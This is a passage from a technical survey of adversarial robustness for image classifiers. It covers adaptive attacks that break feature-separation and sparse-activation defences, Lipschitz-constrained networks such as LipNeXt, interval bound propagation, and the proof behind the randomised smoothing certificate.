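Cross-entropy may have failed so badly because the fixed class centres impose such large margins. The centres are about 14.9 apart. If the model scores each class by minus the squared distance to its centre, an image exactly on its own class's centre scores roughly 14.9² ≈ 222 points higher for that class than for any other. That gap is large enough for the probabilities of the wrong classes to round to zero, which would defeat the attack.

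Pang and colleagues had avoided the rounding problem by attacking their own loss, whose gradient does not vanish in this way. But an attack can raise that loss without bringing the image any closer to being misclassified. Suppose two classes have centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and an image of the first class has features (10, 0). Moving the features to (40, 0) puts them 30 from their own centre, which gives a very high loss, but the other centre is 50 away, so the label stays the same. An attack has to move the features towards another centre, and targeting the difference between two classes' scores does this directly.

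Pang and colleagues had also been reassured by SPSA, their gradient-free attack, which left 37% of images correctly classified, compared with 24.8% for their white-box attack. Square Attack left a similar 35.82%. This agreement was misleading because the true figure was zero, and all three attacks were too weak to get near it. Similar results from two attacks are good evidence of robustness only if at least one of the attacks is close to the best possible. Tramèr and colleagues include this defence among the thirteen they examine, and attribute its apparent strength to gradients that are valid only in a very small region around each input.

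### Keeping only the largest activations

Sparse-activation defences restrict the hidden space by setting most activations to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed a prominent example in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), replacing ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and zeroes the rest. The number k is a fixed fraction γ of the layer's size, so with γ = 0.1 a layer of 1,000 activations keeps 100.

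In a layer of four activations with k = 2, the values (5, 3.01, 3.00, 1) become (5, 3.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change in the image raises the third value by 0.02, the output becomes (5, 0, 3.02, 0), a move of more than 4. Such swaps can occur in every layer, and each one makes the scores jump.

Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. The gradient is accurate between two jumps, but it carries no information about the scores beyond the next one. The defence thus lets a small perturbation move features further, rather than keeping them stable, in the hope that an attacker cannot predict where they will go. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of attacks on recent defences, classifies the defence as gradient masking.

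Attackers can avoid the problem of unhelpful gradients by using attacks that don't rely on them, so Xiao and colleagues also needed a convincing black-box test. They made adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network and transferred them to the defended one, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations if their training started from different random weights, and an image made to fool one often doesn't fool the other. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claim of 50% robustness. Attacks that query the defended model directly are much stronger, and Xiao and colleagues had not tried any.

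Tramèr and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and γ = 0.1. The original paper claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for the ordinary model and 50.0% for the adversarially trained one. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the loss close to an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within perturbations of 0.1% of the input.

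The next attack smoothed out the jumps by averaging. At each step, it makes 20,000 copies of the image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each, computes the gradient for every copy, and moves in the average direction. The jumps largely cancel, which leaves the overall slope of the loss. After 100 steps, which require two million gradients per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary model and 0.16% for the adversarially trained model.

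AutoAttack gave a less complete result on a different network, a DenseNet-121 with a budget of 0.031, where accuracy fell from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. FAB, which depends on the boundary being locally flat, left the clean accuracy of 79.28% unchanged. APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with the cross-entropy loss and 32.34% with the DLR loss, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Here Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat every gradient attack, which is the classic sign of gradient masking. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, accuracy dropped to 8.0%. AutoAttack's standard settings had therefore overestimated this model's robustness by roughly ten points or more.

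The 0.16% result is especially poor because adversarial training without k-winners-take-all normally produces a model with real robustness. Croce and Hein list a ResNet-18 from work on fast adversarial training that kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Adversarial training can only teach a model to resist the perturbations that the training attack finds. If the activation function prevents PGD from finding the harmful ones, the model trains mostly on perturbations that are nearly harmless, and stronger attacks later succeed. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other defences, which were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training was alone. This also gives reason to doubt the 46.7% that Mustafa and colleagues reported for the prototype loss with adversarial training, as PGD was a weak attack on that loss too.

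### What adversarial training accounts for

One of the separation defences, the Max-Mahalanobis model with adversarial training, did remain robust under AutoAttack. It kept 43.48% accuracy, about the same as the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. This suggests that the robustness came entirely from adversarial training rather than from the feature loss.

That reading is plausible, but the two models also differed in size. The Max-Mahalanobis model was a ResNet-32, and the other was a much wider WideResNet-34-10. Matching it with a smaller network could be evidence for the feature loss, though Croce and Hein observe that larger models in their collection were not reliably more robust. The Max-Mahalanobis model was also six percentage points less accurate on clean images.

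In Pang and colleagues' own, better-controlled comparison, adding the feature loss to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by only 1.1 points, to 55.0%. AutoAttack lowered that accuracy by 11.5 points. PGD had therefore overestimated robustness by about ten times the measured gain, so the gain is little evidence that the feature loss helped. The feature loss may have caused part of the overestimate. On this model, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 13.6 points higher than under the full set of attacks, compared with only 0.7 points higher on Mądry and colleagues' model. A tester who relied on cross-entropy would have credited the feature loss with a large improvement.

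Two other models in Croce and Hein's evaluation provide better evidence for these defences. Both are WideResNet-34-10 networks, like Mądry and colleagues'. Mao and colleagues, in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, added a loss on the distances between features to adversarial training, and their model kept 47.41% accuracy under attack. Kumari and colleagues, who also trained against perturbations of the hidden layers, reached 49.12%. These figures were only 2.6 and 3.9 points lower than the papers had reported. So a model whose training acts on hidden features can still be robust.

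It is harder to say how much the features contributed. Adversarially trained models vary a good deal with the details of training. A ResNet-50 from a public software library, adversarially trained without any feature loss, kept 49.25%, more than either of the two feature-based models, though its architecture was different. Gains of three to five points over one baseline could therefore come from the feature loss or from better training in general. Tramèr and colleagues say that anyone who claims the techniques behind the defences they broke are helpful must show it with a strong adaptive attack, but they do not claim that the techniques are worthless.

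All these figures are also upper bounds. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later attacks have improved on it. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) use a program to choose the set of attacks. Starting from an empty set, it repeatedly adds the combination of attack and number of steps that breaks the most additional images per step. They built one set for each of two norms and applied both unchanged to 45 leading defences on RobustBench. For 29 of these defences, they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before.

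### Removing small variations after training

*MeanSparse* is a more recent attempt to add a feature restriction to adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that some features help a model classify ordinary images but change easily under imperceptible perturbations. Adversarial training reduces the influence of these non-robust features without removing them. They argue that the remaining influence comes largely from small variations around each feature's average value. Values near the average are the most common and so carry the least information. Erasing these variations should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly while removing something an attacker can use.

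The method needs no further training. Amini and colleagues take a finished, adversarially trained model and freeze its weights. They pass the training images through it once, recording the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel, which is the grid of activations that one learned filter produces. Then they insert the following operator in front of each activation function:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and output = a otherwise

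where a is the incoming value and α is a single number for the whole network. They choose α by trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the highest robustness without hurting clean accuracy. If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and α is 0.2, the operator replaces everything between 1.9 and 2.1 with 2. A value of 2.07 becomes 2, while 2.30 passes through unchanged.

When Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to the leading models on RobustBench, ℓ∞ accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 (to 75.28%), by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 (to 44.78%) and by 2.6 points on ImageNet (to 62.12%). ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.3 points, to 87.28%. These were records at the time. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and the extra computation was negligible.

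The operator has the same two properties that made k-winners-take-all hard to attack with gradients, though in a milder form. Its output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero, and its output jumps at the edge of the band, in the example from 2 to just above 2.1. Amini and colleagues say they add the operator only after training because most values fall inside the band, where the zero gradient would block the training signal. An attacker's gradient has to pass through the same operator, so it is also blocked for those values.

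Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a standard way round this. The attacker runs the image forward through the real network, including the operator, but on the backward pass replaces the operator with a smooth function that behaves similarly, often one that passes values through unchanged. This suits MeanSparse well because the operator never changes a value by more than ασ.

RobustBench publishes the results of such attacks next to the AutoAttack figures, partly to stop researchers from tailoring new defences to AutoAttack alone. Its April 2026 listing for CIFAR-10 ranked MeanSparse second, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. APGD combined with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, which RobustBench listed as the model's best known robust accuracy. The figure for the same model without MeanSparse was 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench listed 42.25% with MeanSparse and 42.66% without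 it.

| Dataset | Without MeanSparse, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In both cases, the adaptive attack removed the whole gain and left the model with MeanSparse about half a point less accurate than the one without it. That difference is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, especially as the two versions of each model did not face identical attacks. The results do show that the improvement under AutoAttack came from the operator blocking gradients. The gains that Amini and colleagues reported for ImageNet and for the ℓ2 norm were also measured with AutoAttack, so they are open to the same doubt.

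## Limiting how far hidden representations can move

Separation losses widen the gaps between classes without limiting how far a perturbation can move the features. A Lipschitz constant L supplies that limit. For a classifier that turns an image x into a vector of class scores F(x), it means that, in the ℓ2 norm,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂

for every image x and every perturbation δ. If L is known, the margin of each prediction gives a certified radius.

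### The margin certificate

Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by a margin Δ. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close that gap by lowering the top score, raising the other one, or both. If the attacker can move the score vector by a distance r, the most efficient choice is to split the movement evenly, lowering one score by r/√2 and raising the other by r/√2. This narrows the gap by √2·r, and no other movement of the same length narrows it further. A perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it narrows the gap by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

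‖δ‖₂ < Δ / (√2 · L)

The other classes start further behind, so the same radius covers them too.

Scores of 5 and 3 give a margin of 2. With L = 1, the certified radius is 2/1.414 = 1.41. This is the distance the scores must move to meet at 4, since √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. With L = 4, the same margin gives a radius of only 0.35.

The scaling objection does not apply to this certificate, because L grows with the margin. Brau and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 image to show that a large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but a perturbation of length 0.07 eliminated it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, with a margin of only 0.34.

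### Why layer constants multiply

If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, a perturbation of length d has length at most L₁·d after the first layer and L₂·L₁·d after the second. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

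The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute but often far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The error compounds with depth. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a linear network with 110 layers, whose true constant is about 235 and whose product bound is about 10¹⁰. With a margin of 2, the certified radius would be 0.006 using the true constant and about 10⁻¹⁰ using the product bound.

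Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds than the product of the layers' constants, but the computation it requires in their formulation grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Most researchers instead design the network to hold every layer's constant to 1, so that the product bound is tight from the start.

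### Holding every layer to 1

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm. Power iteration estimates this norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and then by its transpose, until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping too early makes the certified radius slightly too large.

Dividing by the norm also weakens useful signals. A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.25, so anything the network encodes in the second direction loses three quarters of its length. Over many layers, the differences between classes can shrink along with the perturbations, which leaves small margins.

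Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and a product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network. One way to obtain such a matrix is to train an unrestricted square matrix θ, form A = θ − θᵀ, and use the matrix exponential exp(A) as the weights. In two dimensions, A has the form

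A = [ 0, −t ; t, 0 ]

and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t. Convolutions are harder to constrain, because a small kernel acts on the whole image as a very large matrix. Some methods move to frequency space, where the convolution splits into many small matrix multiplications.

Activation functions can lose signal too. ReLU turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. Lipschitz networks therefore often use MinMax, which sorts activations in pairs. MinMax turns (−4, 3) into (3, −4), which still has length 5.

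### What expressive power is lost

In principle, a classifier does not need the steep functions that a Lipschitz constant of 1 rules out. With two classes, the score can be the distance to any chosen decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, makes the same decisions as any other classifier with that boundary, and gives the largest certificates possible.

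Whether a network of constrained layers can represent such a function depends on its components. ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot represent even the absolute value |x| without reducing its slope. Norm-constrained networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function that has a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, the case that matters for most classifiers. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that, for some simple functions, the ℓ∞ radius that standard Lipschitz layers can certify must shrink as the number of inputs grows.

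Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the constraint also rules it out. Lipschitz networks of ordinary size tend to underfit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, reports that limited capacity kept these models from learning large margins even when the training loss gave large margins more weight.

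### From Parseval networks to LiResNet

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues proposed Parseval networks, which add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss. This makes each weight matrix W only approximately orthogonal, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is not exactly 1. A year later, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed Lipschitz-margin training, which requires the correct class to lead by √2·L·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. This is the margin needed to certify a radius of ε.

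GloRo networks (2021) express the same requirement through an extra "not certified" class, whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. If the top two scores are 5 and 3 and L = 1, the extra class scores 4.41 at ε = 1, which is below 5, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 2 it scores 5.83, so the prediction is not certified.

Residual networks remained difficult to bound. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch of layers, so if the branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2. Ten such blocks give a bound of 1,024. LiResNet, which Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the activation function out of the branch. The input and branch then combine into a single linear map, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. Training penalises the product of these norms, with a loss that concentrates on the incorrect classes closest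 to outscoring the correct one. On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 35.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. BRONet, which builds its orthogonal layers from reflections in frequency space, raised this to 37.6%.

### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones performed little better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attributed this to the computation needed to produce orthogonal matrices. Earlier methods trained unrestricted parameters and converted them into orthogonal weights, or repeatedly estimated norms during training. LipNeXt trains the orthogonal matrices directly, and its largest models have one and two billion parameters.

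An ordinary gradient step would leave a matrix X no longer orthogonal. The LipNeXt optimiser instead turns the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix A (one with Aᵀ = −A) and updates

X ← X · exp(A)

exp(A) is a rotation, so X remains orthogonal. In two dimensions, an update can change a 30° rotation to a 30.5° rotation, and the optimiser adjusts only the angle.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large models train with small steps, so a few terms of its power series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, the optimiser approximates the exponential as I + A + A²/2. It adds one or two more terms for larger steps and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1.

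The approximation leaves a small error. In two dimensions, a step of 0.03 radians lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million, so a million such steps in the same direction would add roughly 10%. The optimiser therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each pass through the training data. It also periodically returns to an earlier point and repeats only half the movement made since then, which stabilises training. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the end-of-pass correction, and to 72.4% without the periodic return.

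Hu and colleagues also removed convolutions. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution does nothing but shift the image, with a possible change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts the channels directly. One sixteenth of them move one pixel to the left, and equal shares move right, up and down, while the other three quarters stay in place. Each block of the network works as follows:

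1. Add a learned value to each position, so that the network can tell where in the image it is.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shift a quarter of them, and undo the mixing.
3. Apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
4. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

Every step has a constant of 1, so a stack of 32 blocks does too. Only the shifts move information between positions before the final pooling. Without them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

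The next table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The three ℓ2 radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
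| BRONet layers, generated images | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 256M | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At about the same size, LipNeXt beat BRONet at every radius, by up to 3.4 points. AOL, an older design with nearly orthogonal layers, did better at the largest radius but was ten points less accurate on clean images. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images generated by a diffusion model solved this problem. At a radius of 108/255, the extra images raised the 256M model's certified accuracy by 11.6 points, while then doubling its size added only 0.9.

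For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius, so each certified figure has its own clean accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Clean | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
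| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt beats LiResNet by 8.2 points and has more than twice its clean accuracy. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with them.

On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 for every doubling of the parameter count, with no sign of levelling off at one billion parameters. Making it deeper than 32 blocks added less than one point. The one-billion-parameter model also trained faster than the 86-million-parameter BRONet, taking 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors compared with 10.5, partly because LipNeXt trains reliably in 16-bit arithmetic.

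### Interval bound propagation for ℓ∞ budgets

These ℓ2 guarantees are weak evidence of robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 8/255 · √3072 ≈ 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. A BRONet kept only 21.0% accuracy under attack at this ℓ∞ budget, although other methods can certify about 35%.

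Many of those methods use interval bound propagation (IBP). The ℓ∞ ball around an image is a box, in which each pixel value can vary by up to ε in either direction. IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for every activation, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the reverse. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

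Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where the outputs serve directly as the scores of classes A and B:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (0.5, 0.3), the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the prediction is A. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Score A then lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and score B between 0 and 0.4. A therefore leads by at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so no perturbation within ε can change the prediction.

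With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.4 to 1.2 for A and 0 to 0.6 for B. The worst-case lead calculated from these limits is now −0.2, so the proof fails even though the prediction is still robust. A is lowest when x₁ is 0.3 and B is highest when x₁ is 0.7. No single input can have both values, and the true worst-case lead is 0.2. IBP treats every activation as if it could vary independently, and in a deep network the resulting errors grow from layer to layer.

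Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove but usually reduces clean accuracy a lot. It computes the training loss from the worst scores in the output box, using the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, this IBP loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss. Lowering it shrinks the output box until the correct class has the highest score everywhere inside it.

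Training with tighter bounds on the outputs has, unexpectedly, given worse results than training with looser ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to looser bounds producing a smoother loss that is easier to minimise.

Recent methods mix IBP with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two losses, and SABR propagates a smaller box around an adversarial example. The resulting loss is no longer guaranteed to exceed the true worst-case loss, so a verifier tries to prove robustness after training by splitting the problem into smaller cases until it settles each one or runs out of time.

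### Certified accuracy at 8/255

The best recent certified accuracy for a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 35.84%, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Their method, AD-CERT, combines the IBP loss with a term that trains the network to match the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher. The teacher kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified nearly all the images it classified correctly under that attack.

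| Method | Clean | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST (De Palma) | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |

The ReLU networks differ in certified accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points (56 of 10,000 test images), and chance could account for much of that. The same paper reports a second result for AD-CERT, 35.60%, with the same settings. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the main methods equally thoroughly and concluded that progress at this budget had stalled. They also found that plain IBP was still among the best choices for users who put clean accuracy first, and that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set, which inflates the reported scores.

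SortNet, the network from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, is about five points ahead. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 in the ℓ∞ norm itself, so a perturbation of size ε moves each score by at most ε, and the certified radius is Δ/2. Each neuron sorts the distances between its inputs and a set of learned values, then takes a weighted sum in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained SortNet with ten million generated images and reached 41.78%, with 54.75% clean accuracy. This is higher than any of the 2026 results for certified training.

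### Cost compared with randomised smoothing

A Lipschitz network gives both the prediction and its certified radius in one forward pass per image. The certificate is deterministic, whereas a smoothing certificate holds only with high probability. Randomised smoothing has to estimate how often the network predicts each class under noise, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 samples per image, according to Delattre and Cao. Certifying 1,000 images this way takes at least ten million forward passes. Hu and colleagues point out that most studies of smoothing certify at most 1,000 test images for this reason.

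In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared their Lipschitz network with randomised smoothing on the task of labelling every pixel of a street scene. Their network was about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates, and it certified an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds.

Certified training lacks this advantage when it depends on a verifier. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP models on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which models performed best.

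Smoothing takes more computation, but it works with any classifier, including transformers. Averaging over noise gives the smoothed classifier a Lipschitz bound, so the layers need no constraint. Smoothing also certifies larger ℓ2 radii, up to about 3 in Delattre and Cao's comparison, against about 0.5 for Lipschitz networks. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines constrained layers with averaging over internal noise.

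## The guarantee behind randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains its certificate from noise instead of from constraints on the layers. It starts with a base classifier f, which can be any function that assigns a label to an image, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. If f labels a noisy copy of a panda photograph "panda" with probability 0.9 and "gibbon" with probability 0.1, then g labels the photograph "panda", regardless of how f labels the clean photograph.

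The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 · √3072 ≈ 28. At that noise level, most of the certified radii in this section's examples are below 1.

### The certified radius

Let A be the most probable class under noise, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g still returns A for x + δ whenever ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

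R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability p and returns the value that the variable falls below with probability p.

| p | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ⁻¹(p) | −1.28 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

The normal curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

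With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's probability, p_B. If p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. Without p_B, we would have to assume that one other class has all of the remaining 0.2, and could certify a radius of only 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.

Raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 nearly doubles the two-class radius, and the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can reach every point in the space of images, so p_A can equal 1 only if f returns A almost everywhere.

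The theorem holds for any f, including a random one. It also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which is essential because testers can only estimate these probabilities by sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still gives the formula as the standard certificate for Gaussian smoothing.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose f labels noisy copies of x as A with probability p_A > 1/2, and an attacker moves the image to x + δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on x + δ. The base classifier has not changed, so the region of image space it labels A is the same. That region has probability p_A under the old Gaussian, and g still returns A if the region's probability under the new one is above one half.

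Nobody knows the shape of this region for a deep network, so the proof uses the worst case, which is the region with the lowest probability under the new Gaussian among all regions with probability p_A under the old one.

At any point z, the new density divided by the old density is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

where δ·(z − x) is an inner product. Nothing else in the expression depends on z, so the ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It is lowest far behind x and rises steadily in the direction of the attack.

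The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that we can build the worst region by adding the points with the lowest ratio until the old probability reaches p_A. Suppose, for example, that the space had only four cells, each with an old probability of 25%, and that their new probabilities were 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. A region with an old probability of 75% must contain three cells, and its new probability is lowest, at 50%, if it consists of the first three. Exchanging any of them for the fourth would leave the old probability at 75% and raise the new one.

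For the two Gaussians, filling the region in this order produces a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The noise along any single direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so for the half-space to have an old probability of p_A, its boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ.

The attack moves the centre of the noise towards this boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖. Dividing by σ to measure it in standard deviations, the probability of A in the worst case is

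Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Since Φ(0) = 1/2, this is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the two-class theorem.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 from x. After a perturbation of length 0.3, A's probability is still at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. After a perturbation of length 0.64, it may be only 50%.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, A's probability can fall below one half and still be the highest. The proof therefore uses a second half-space for the rival class B, far out in the direction of δ, where the ratio is highest. By the same lemma, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ). The prediction is guaranteed not to change while this upper limit is below the lower limit for A, which is true when ‖δ‖ < R.

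In the example with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.42 can lower A's probability to 50% but can raise B's to at most 33%. The two limits meet at 41% when the perturbation reaches length 0.53, which is why knowing p_B increased the certified radius from 0.42 to 0.53.

### Discarded noisy copies still count

The proof compares the probability of one fixed region under two Gaussians, so p_A must be a share of all noisy copies, including any the system discards. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied systems that discard some copies, for example because the network is unsure about them. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the rest are labelled A, the probability to use in the formula is 0.09, not 0.9.

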